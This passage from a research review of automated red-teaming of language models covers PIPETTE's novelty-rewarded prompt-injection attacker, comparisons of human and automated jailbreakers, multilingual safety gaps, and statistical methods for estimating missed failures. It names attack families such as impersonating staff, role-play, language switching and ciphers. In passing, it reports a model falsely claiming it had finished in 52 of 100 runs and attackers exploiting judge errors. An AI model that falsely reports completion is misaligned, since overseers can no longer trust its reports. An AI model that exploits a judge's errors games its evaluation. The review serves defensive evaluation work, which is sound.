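To score a new attack, the system rebuilds the attack's description from the dictionary and picks out the five strategies with the largest weights. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how completely these strategies explain the attack. The explainability score is this rating rescaled to run from 0, for an unfamiliar attack, to 1, for a familiar one.

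The rating scale is so strict that an attack can score 0 even when the dictionary explains more than half of it. The grader divides the attack into components and gives critical ones a weight of 2 and others a weight of 1. Suppose an attack has two critical components and one minor one, and the dictionary explains one critical component and the minor one. The explained share is 3/5, which earns a rating of 2, but the missing critical component lowers the rating to 1, so the explainability score is 0. A score of 0.20 therefore doesn't mean that an attacker has found a fifth of all strategies.

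He and colleagues used the score to track each attacker during training. Every 25 steps, they built a dictionary from all the successes so far and used it to score attacks from ChatInject, a separate collection. The score should rise if the attacker kept finding strategies that also appear in ChatInject.

The two older attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, apparently missed some of the strategies used in ChatInject attacks. Those attacks succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B in 46% of 420 cases, so their strategies work on that target. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B, and PISmith's stagnated or drifted down after the first two dictionaries. PIPETTE's attacker later reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same two models.

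Each dictionary covers all of PISmith's successes up to that point, so PISmith's downward drift can't mean that it lost strategies. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies came to dominate the dictionary. Because the dictionary has only 32 columns, a rare strategy can disappear from it while the attacks that used that strategy are still in the collection. The score therefore measures what the dictionary retains, which may be less than the attacker found. Nobody has checked the grader against human ratings. He and colleagues also don't claim that low coverage is the only reason for the weaker defenders.

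### Why the strategy memory combines old and new records

PIPETTE's attacker earns an extra reward of

success × (1 − explainability score)

where success is 1 or 0. A failed attack earns nothing for being new, and a successful attack earns little if the dictionary already explains it.

The system also calculates the advantage for this reward separately from the one for success. Suppose all six attacks in a group succeed, five in a familiar way and one in an entirely new way. The success reward gives all six an advantage of zero. The novelty reward has a mean of 1/6 and a standard deviation of 0.373, so the new attack gets an advantage of 2.24 and the others get −0.45. Novelty has half the weight of success, but here only novelty distinguishes the attacks.

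The dictionary has to change as the attacker learns. A fixed dictionary, like Padmakumar and colleagues' reference set, would keep rewarding the same strategy as new. A dictionary built only from the latest attacks would reward a return to old strategies. PIPETTE therefore rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps from the records it has kept and any new ones that score below 0.5. The cut-off keeps near-copies from crowding out rare strategies.

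The attacker still gets rewarded for some repetition, because a new strategy keeps its full novelty reward until the next rebuild. At 72 attacks per step, the attacker can write up to 1,800 attacks between rebuilds.

He and colleagues argue for this design but don't compare it with a fixed dictionary or a recent-only one. Their comparison with the older attackers is also uneven. PIPETTE's attacker worked on 12 task pairs per step and the others on four, for totals of 3,000 and 1,000 visits to a task pair over the run, so some of its breadth may come from working on more tasks.

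### People and automated search on the same list

Goals that people have already achieved give a firmer test of what automated search misses. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a prize competition in prompt injection with more than 500 participants. In 29 scenarios, they also ran an automated search with the same goal, model and defence. The search kept its best attacks in a MAP-Elites grid and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite them.

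In every scenario, at least one person made the target fail. The search did so in 69% of scenarios within 800 queries, so the other nine (31%) contain failures it missed. A current attacker model would probably miss fewer.

The gap between 69% and 100% is weaker evidence about the relative skill of people and machines than it may appear, because the human figure counts a scenario as broken if anyone broke it. If 200 people each had an independent 2% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed 98% of the time. The search had one run per scenario, without restarts, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would help it considerably. They also note that it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

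Comparing individuals gives a different result. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. This comparison is still uneven, because people spent different amounts of effort on different scenarios and a human attempt takes far more time than an automated one. Participants also competed to find the shortest successful attack, so many of their submissions were probably refinements of an earlier success.

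The comparison counts scenarios, so it doesn't show whether people used attack families that the search lacked. The search tried encodings, several languages, different file formats and various disguises without specific instructions to do so, but Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in an informal review of the results.

Results on other benchmarks favour automation more clearly. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) cites studies on Crucible, AIRTBench and HarmBench in which automated attackers found more vulnerabilities than people did, faster and at lower cost. Gaikwad accepts those results but rejects the conclusion that human testers are becoming unnecessary. A benchmark's list of harms is fixed in advance, so the benchmark measures how thoroughly an attacker searches that list but can't reveal harms missing from it.

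### Failures that nobody listed

A threat model states which harms, attacks and settings a test covers. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a threat model was written for and the people who use the system. According to Gaikwad, developers who write in English and work mainly under American or British law tend to leave out harms that occur elsewhere. An automated attacker then searches more thoroughly for the harms on their list, but its results don't show that the list is incomplete.

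Gaikwad compares this with the history of cryptography. For about two decades, academic researchers judged systems by the strength of their mathematics. A 1993 survey of cash machine fraud found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, poor deployment and human procedures. Researchers from other backgrounds later discovered attacks that recover a secret key from a device's timing or power use.

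Gaikwad also ran a small experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, starting with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The 25 requests about copyright tested ability more than safety, since the model could recite English lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones, so Gaikwad excluded them. The remaining 75 drew no unsafe responses in English and between five and eight in each of the other languages, for a total of 35 in 375 (9.3%) across the five translations.

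Gaikwad reports a p-value of 0.0013 for the difference. That test treats the 375 attempts as independent, but they are the same 75 requests in five languages, so the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. No native speaker checked the responses, and errors by the translator or the small judge model could account for some of the failures. Still, all five languages had failures that English didn't.

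Every request in the experiment came from HarmBench's list, so it doesn't demonstrate an unlisted failure category. The result is better evidence that an English-only test misses listed failures, because switching languages is an attack family. An automated attacker can close that kind of gap, since the search Nasr and colleagues ran switched languages on its own.

The argument that these loops miss truly unlisted harms is stronger than the evidence for it. The judge defines what counts as a success, so an attacker that happens to find an unlisted harm normally gets no reward and moves on. Gaikwad says it would count against the argument if an automated attacker restricted to an English-centred list found local harms as often as testers who live with them.

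Incident reports could also extend the list after release. Gaikwad agrees that this helps and thinks it may explain why the 9.3% is so far below the 79% that another team measured on GPT-4 in 2023. But incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so the developers may never learn of a harm that nobody reports in English.

Some harms also involve more than the exchange between one attacker and one model. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that current testing concentrates on flaws in models and neglects the systems and organisations around them. For example, people may come to rely on a system too much, or two components may fail only in combination. A judge that reads one response at a time would have trouble detecting either problem. Majumdar and colleagues propose a framework but do not measure how often testing misses such failures.

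### How much memory policy explains

Memory policy isn't the cause when a category is missing from the list. Longer lists and better judges have to come first.

The seeds and the attacker model also matter before memory does, because the attacker can't remember an attack family it has never tried. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) compares language models attacking the same deliberately vulnerable computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited the system in 85% of runs but never reused login details. GPT-4o-mini fully exploited it in only 56% of runs, but 98 of its 100 runs followed different routes.

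Memory starts to matter once an attack has worked, because the attacker can then follow it up, abandon it or avoid repeating it. Memory is therefore a plausible cause of missed families and missed listed categories, but its effect is hard to separate from the reward's. PIPETTE's dictionary works only through the novelty reward, and a GRPO attacker without a buffer stores its past in the same weights that the reward changes.

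Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, compared attackers that store different things. Each attacker first searched for attacks on agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It then had one attempt at each new test case, using only what it had stored. These averages cover two agents and three benchmarks:

| What the attacker stores | ASR on new cases |
|---|---|
| An archive of the best attacks (T-MAP) | 31.9% |
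| A bank of seeds | 32.2% |
| An attack program | 32.8% |
| A library of strategies | 30.2% |
| Recipes for rewriting and nesting prompts | 24.2% |
| Explanations of why attacks work | 47.0% |

Four very different kinds of store ended up within three points of one another. Mao and colleagues' attacker, which stored explanations, led by 14 points, but that lead can't be credited to the store alone. Its whole search procedure was different, and it searched with Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while the others used Qwen-3.7-Max.

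Another of their tests comes closer to isolating the effect of memory. Every ten rounds, a separate model reviews the attacker's store for gaps in coverage, among other faults. Removing this reviewer lowered the success rate during the search only slightly, from 74.00% to 72.46%, but lowered the success rate on new cases by 17.78 points. The reviews seem to have made what the attacker found more useful on new cases, and an evaluator who measured only success during the search would have missed this.

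Two of the attack methods that He and colleagues tested also handle past attempts differently. TAP grows a tree of attacks and prunes the weak branches, while the genetic search keeps its candidates in a MAP-Elites grid and doesn't prune early. With the same attacker and judge models and about 250 attempts per task pair, TAP broke 40% of the 40 pairs on an undefended Qwen3.6-27B, and the genetic search broke 70%. On GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 50% and 92.5%. Keeping weaker candidates may have helped the genetic search, but the two methods also write new attacks in different ways.

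Nasr and colleagues made the closest comparison of memory stores. They compared their grid, which keeps separate populations, with a simple evolutionary search that uses a single database. The grid worked better in a few settings, but they give no figures and doubt that the choice of algorithm matters much.

Memory can also hide a failure that the system has found again. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) describes a code scanner that merges a returning bug into its old record, which is marked as fixed, and leaves the bug out of the report.

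None of these studies plants known failures in a target and then varies only the memory policy. FLIRT compared replacement rules and RedCodeAgent compared memory settings, each keeping the attacker and target fixed, but nobody knew how many failures those targets had. The study of attacks on a vulnerable computer system used known weaknesses but varied the attacker model instead of the memory policy. Without an experiment that does both, we can't tell what share of missed failures is due to memory policy.

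## How can an evaluator estimate what a run has missed?

Outside an experiment, an evaluator doesn't know how many ways the target can fail. After a run, the evaluator has only a log of attacks and verdicts. Diversity measures are the usual first check on that log, but they describe only the attacks the run found, and each fails to detect some kind of repetition.

### Ten attacks, several measures

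Suppose a run against the pharmacy chatbot ends with ten successful attacks. Eight posed as staff and two used role-play, so the run succeeded with two of the four attack families on the evaluator's list. Three attacks revealed customer data, three produced unsafe dosage advice, two produced insults and two produced refunds.

Each attack is 20 words long, and only one of its 19 two-word sequences appears in any of the others. Suppose also that the cosine distance between two embeddings is 0.2 if the attacks caused the same kind of failure and 0.6 if they didn't, regardless of which families the attacks belong to.

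| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Unique prompts | 100% |
| Self-BLEU, two-word sequences only | 0.05 |
| Average cosine distance | 0.53 |
| Shannon evenness over failure categories | 0.99 |
| Simpson's index over failure categories | 0.74 (maximum 0.75) |
| Coverage of failure categories | 4 of 4 |
| Shannon evenness over attack families | 0.36 |
| Simpson's index over attack families | 0.32 (maximum 0.75) |
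| Coverage of attack families | 2 of 4 |

Only the last three rows reveal that the run relied mostly on one kind of attack.

The percentage of unique prompts detects only exact copies, and Self-BLEU and other measures based on word sequences (n-grams) miss paraphrases. Self-BLEU also depends on sample size, because a phrase is more likely to recur among 1,000 attacks than among ten. Scores from different papers are hard to compare because sample sizes vary and because some papers count single words while others count sequences of up to five.

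Embedding distance can detect paraphrases, but it is also affected by topic and length. OpenAI's style measure removes much of the effect of topic, and Tava's attack diversity retention compares only attacks on the same request. Average distance can also be the same for sets with very different amounts of variety. Five copies of one attack and five of a completely different one have an average pairwise distance of 25/45, or 0.56, the same as ten attacks that are all 0.56 apart. The Vendi score, which estimates the number of effectively different attacks, is 2 for the first set and 6 for the second.

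The evenness indices start from labels. If pᵢ is the share of attacks with label i, and there are k labels, Shannon evenness is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln k, and Simpson's index is 1 − Σ pᵢ², the formula that Yun and colleagues used for failure categories. The choice of k matters. With all four listed families, the example's Shannon evenness is 0.36, but if the evaluator counts only the two families that the run found, it doubles to 0.72. (PIPETTE's explainability score needs no fixed labels, but it relies on a language model's ratings.)

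Coverage shows which categories on the list are empty, but not how thoroughly the run explored the others. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) count a category as covered once its highest-scoring attack passes a threshold. Their search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open model, and covered all six categories, but six vulnerabilities, one per category, would have given the same coverage.

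A longer run also makes it more likely that the judge will fill a category with a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 500 attempts at a category where the target never fails will produce at least one false alarm 99% of the time. Coverage is therefore useful only if someone confirms the success that fills each category.

### When two success rates measure different things

An evaluator might also compare a run's attack success rate with a published one and take a lower rate as a sign that the run missed something. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), such a comparison requires that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing and that the measurements be accurate.

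One of their examples fails the first condition. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival attack. Their attack sampled 392 responses to each harmful request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the rival attack sampled one response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

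Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat with no attack, sampling 50 responses to each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model with about as many attempts, though with a slightly different judge. An automated attacker scored on its best result from many attempts should at least do better than sending the unmodified request that many times.

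Red-teaming loops also differ in what their percentages measure. FLIRT's 85% is a share of all attempts, while Rainbow Teaming's 92% is a share of the prompts left in its archive, so the two figures don't show which attacker is stronger or which missed less.

The second condition depends on the judge. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

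where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge flags and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two targets both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%. These figures correspond to a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on one target, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the other.

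Two memory policies could produce the same kind of false difference on a single target, because their runs contain different attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues note that attacks ending in garbled text may get confused replies, which judges tend to mistake for successes.

An evaluator who has measured the judge's error rates can correct for them:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The correction can be large. *Agentic Security* (2026) considers a simple scorer that looks for stock phrases in replies, with a TPR of about 0.9 and an FPR of about 0.3. If 5% of attacks really succeed, the measured ASR is 33%, and six of every seven reported successes are false. The formula recovers the 5%, but it is sensitive to errors in the FPR. An evaluator who took the FPR to be 0.28 instead of 0.3 would estimate a success rate of 8%.

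### Estimating from rare finds

The attack families that a run found only once give a clue to how much it missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought this idea to software testing from ecology. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to find faults. Böhme compares it to an ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species the sample lacks. Both can use an estimator that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, while they were breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher:

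chance that the next draw is new ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of draws and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, called singletons. If 1,000 successful attacks include five families that appear only once, the chance that the next success comes from a new family is about 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

To see why, suppose we set aside one of the 1,000 successes at random. Its family will be missing from the other 999 only if that success was a singleton, which has a probability of five in 1,000.

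Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on an image library and counted each path through the code as a species. The number of singletons, which are paths that only one input had taken, fell from 447 in 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours to 95 in 124.8 million after 24 hours. The estimated chance of a new path per input therefore fell to about a ninth of what it had been, and the expected wait for the next one rose from a minute and a half to about 15 minutes. Judging only by the time since the last new path, discovery might seem to have sped up, because that time was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark.

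The estimate is much less certain with 1,000 attacks than with 100 million inputs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee, due to McAllester and Ortiz, that with 1,000 independent draws the true chance is within about 16 percentage points of the estimate, with 95% confidence. The usual error is far smaller than this worst-case limit, but the data alone don't guarantee anything close to 0.5%.

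Many families can be missing even when the chance of finding something new is small. The missing 0.5% could be one family or 50 families that each account for 0.01% of successes. To estimate the total number of species, Böhme uses the Chao1 estimator, which adds roughly f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already seen, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice. In the AFL run, the estimated total was about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the first estimate looks too high and the second was certainly too low.

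Both estimators also depend on what counts as one kind. In the pharmacy example, neither family was a singleton, so the estimated chance of a new family is zero, although ten attacks are far too few to justify that estimate. If the evaluator groups the attacks by exact wording, all ten are singletons and the estimate is 100%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes the same effect, in which grouping by wording separates paraphrases and inflates the number of singletons.

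Attacks with several labels can also inflate the estimate. The same problem occurs in fuzzing, where one input can reach many new pieces of code at once. In an invented example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the hundredth input raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021, so the estimated probability becomes an impossible 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain a singleton, which gives 3/100. An evaluator whose attacks combine several strategies could do the same and count an attack with three new strategies only once.

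### Whose next attack?

The 0.5% describes the next success from the same attacker. Böhme notes that such estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. If the attacker model never writes ciphers, failures caused by ciphers don't affect the estimate, however often other attackers would use ciphers.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to reports from people testing a product before release. Each draw is a user's encounter with a defect, so the result estimates how often users will meet a defect that testing didn't reveal. An attacker's log can't be used for this estimate because users don't write prompts the way an attacker does.

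The bound holds on average, but a single sample can give an estimate that is too low. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples of 25 encounters, and in 89% of samples of 100. The estimate also applies only to the current version of the product. After a repair, users may reach defects that the repaired one had blocked, so the count has to start again.

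Evaluators usually check an estimate repeatedly and stop when it looks low enough, so they are likely to stop when it is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, November 2026) proposes an upper bound that allows for this. The bound has a chosen probability of holding at every point during testing, so evaluators can check it as often as they like.

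Li and colleagues' method resembles a gambler betting against the claim that the chance of a new kind of failure is at least u. Each test without a new failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λu, where λ is the size of the bet, and each new failure multiplies it by 1 + λ(u − 1). If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to gain, so a twentyfold gain is good evidence against it. In a simplified version with λ = 1 and u = 1%, the money grows twentyfold after 302 tests without a new failure. But always betting λ = 1 would lose 99% of the money on one new failure, so Li and colleagues average over many bet sizes and starting times.

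On records of real sessions with coding agents, the method gave a tighter bound than those based on Good–Turing. But it assumes that the tests are independent draws from the tasks the system will face in use. An extension allows tests to be chosen differently if the evaluator knows how the selection differs from real use. To apply this to an automated attacker, the evaluator would have to know how often real users would write each attack.

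### How the memory policy distorts the estimate

Good–Turing also assumes that one draw doesn't affect the next, but an attacker's memory is meant to let earlier attempts influence later ones. Adaptive fuzzers have the same problem, because they save any input that reaches new code and generate variants of it.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk for greybox fuzzers. An engineer who trusted them might stop a test orders of magnitude too early. Lee and Böhme later compared three estimators designed for adaptive fuzzing on eight programs. One was at least 100 times too low on every program, while the other two were on average about 30 and 70 times too high.

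Whether Good–Turing overestimates or underestimates the rate of new finds depends on the attacker's memory policy. Suppose a loop that imitates its successes finds one new family in every 100 successes and always copies a new find immediately. After 1,000 successes it has found ten new families, but at most the latest has been seen only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the rate of new families is therefore at most 0.1%, while the real rate is 1%.

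Suppose an attacker with a novelty reward can reach only 14 families and tries each one before repeating any. After 14 successes, it has found each family exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success comes from a new family is then 100%, even though the real chance is zero.

In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024), Liyanage, Lee and colleagues partly correct this bias. They divide the log into stretches during which the fuzzer changes little, then shuffle the inputs within each stretch before estimating. On four of five programs, their error in predicting how fast the fuzzer would reach new code was at most a tenth of the standard method's.

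A simpler option for evaluating an attacker is to freeze its exemplars, archive or weights at the end of the run and draw a fresh sample of attacks. If each attack starts from the same frozen memory, the draws are independent and Good–Turing applies. The result describes only the frozen attacker, which might be stuck in one family that further search would have left.

### Comparing two runs

Capture–recapture is another method from ecology. Ecologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have similarly used the overlap between independent inspectors' findings.

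Suppose two runs with different memory policies find 12 and 10 attack families, and eight families appear in both. The first run found eight of the second run's ten, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all families, the total is 12/0.8, which is the same as

12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together the runs found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 families, so the estimate is that one is missing.

The estimate changes a lot with small changes in labelling. If the evaluator decides that one shared family is two different ones, the overlap falls to seven and the estimate rises to 17. Merging one more pair instead raises the overlap to nine and lowers the estimate to 13.

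Shared blind spots are a bigger problem. If both runs use the same attacker model and it never writes ciphers, neither run will find any family of failures that depends on them. There could be 15 such families, for a real total of 30, and the overlap between the runs would still be eight. A shared judge has the same effect if it never recognises a certain kind of failure.

The estimate can be too low even if both runs could reach every family. Suppose there are 20 families, and each run has a 90% chance of finding each of ten easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of ten hard ones. On average, each run finds ten families and the two share 8.2. The estimate is then 10 × 10 / 8.2, or about 12 instead of 20. The overlap is large because both runs tend to find the same easy families, and a large overlap lowers the estimate.

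If the runs specialise in different families, the estimate is too high instead. Two of the attackers that Yun and colleagues tested settled in different failure categories, so they apparently found no failures in common, and the formula would give no answer. An evaluator can make the check more informative by changing the attacker model and the seeds as well as the memory policy, but two language models may still miss the same failures.

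### Planted failures and restarts

A more direct test is to plant failures in the target and count how many the attacker finds. For example, an evaluator could train a copy of the pharmacy chatbot to fail in 20 specific ways, five for each attack family. If a run finds 12, its detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 81%. The breakdown by family may be more useful than the total, because it shows the evaluator where to search next. The run might have found all ten failures that involve posing as staff or role-play, two of the five that involve switching languages, and none that involve uploaded documents.

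An evaluator can measure what a run missed if the target's weaknesses are known in advance. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* used a deliberately vulnerable system with three weak services. The model qwen2.5-coder exploited all three in 25 of 100 runs, and in 52 runs it reported too early that it had finished. On an ordinary target, whose weaknesses aren't known, an evaluator might have accepted those 52 runs as complete.

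Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) propose a similar test of fuzzing estimators in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*. They plan to generate programs in which they know how much code a fuzzer can reach, and to compare fuzzers with and without feedback. The equivalent for red teaming would be to run the same attacker against planted failures with its memory on and off.

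Planted failures may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the evaluator can plant only kinds of failure that somebody has thought of.

Restarts work on any target. If each run has a 25% chance of full success, as with qwen2.5-coder, five independent runs have a 76% chance of at least one full success, and ten have a 94% chance. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which fully exploited the system most often, used 48 different strategies in its 100 runs, so a single run would have shown little of that range. These are small, older models, but a current attacker can also vary from run to run. Each restart should begin with different seeds and an empty memory, because an attacker that remembers old successes may return to them.

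### A second judge, a human reader and a longer plot

The evaluator should also rescore the attacks with a judge that the search did not use. If one family's success rate falls from 80% to 10% under the new judge while the others hardly change, the attacker has probably learned to exploit the first judge's errors in that family. Two judges can share errors, so someone still has to read some of the replies.

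An evaluator can estimate how common false alarms are from a random sample, but such a sample often misses rare families. A sample of 100 successes has a 5% chance of missing a family that makes up 3% of all successes, and a 61% chance of missing one that makes up 0.5%. The evaluator can improve the odds by grouping the attacks by embedding and reading a few from each group.

Evaluators also need to read attacks that the judge rejected. If they find two real successes among 200 rejected attacks, a log with 10,000 rejections probably contains about 100, though the true number could easily be several times larger or smaller.

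Reading logs can also help evaluators find events they have miscategorized. An earlier draft of the study of the vulnerable system counted 91 events as refusals by Claude, but a check of the full logs showed that all 91 were errors from an overloaded server.

The evaluator can plot the diversity of successful attacks alongside the attack success rate (ASR), using the same number of successes for each point so that sample size doesn't affect the diversity measure. Rising ASR with falling diversity suggests that the attacker is narrowing its search. The plot should cover the whole run because narrowing can start late, as it did with Zymet and colleagues' less exploratory attacker.

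The number of families found so far belongs on the same plot, but a curve can look flat while it is still rising. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, examined week-long fuzzing runs on 32 programs. The amount of code reached seemed to level off on an ordinary time axis, but for 31 of the programs it kept rising on a logarithmic axis, where each step is ten times as long as the last.

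An attacker that finds ten new failure families with every tenfold increase in attempts will find about 0.5 between attempts 9,000 and 10,000. A plot of families found against attempts will look flat there, but if the attacker keeps behaving the same way, it will find ten more families by attempt 100,000.
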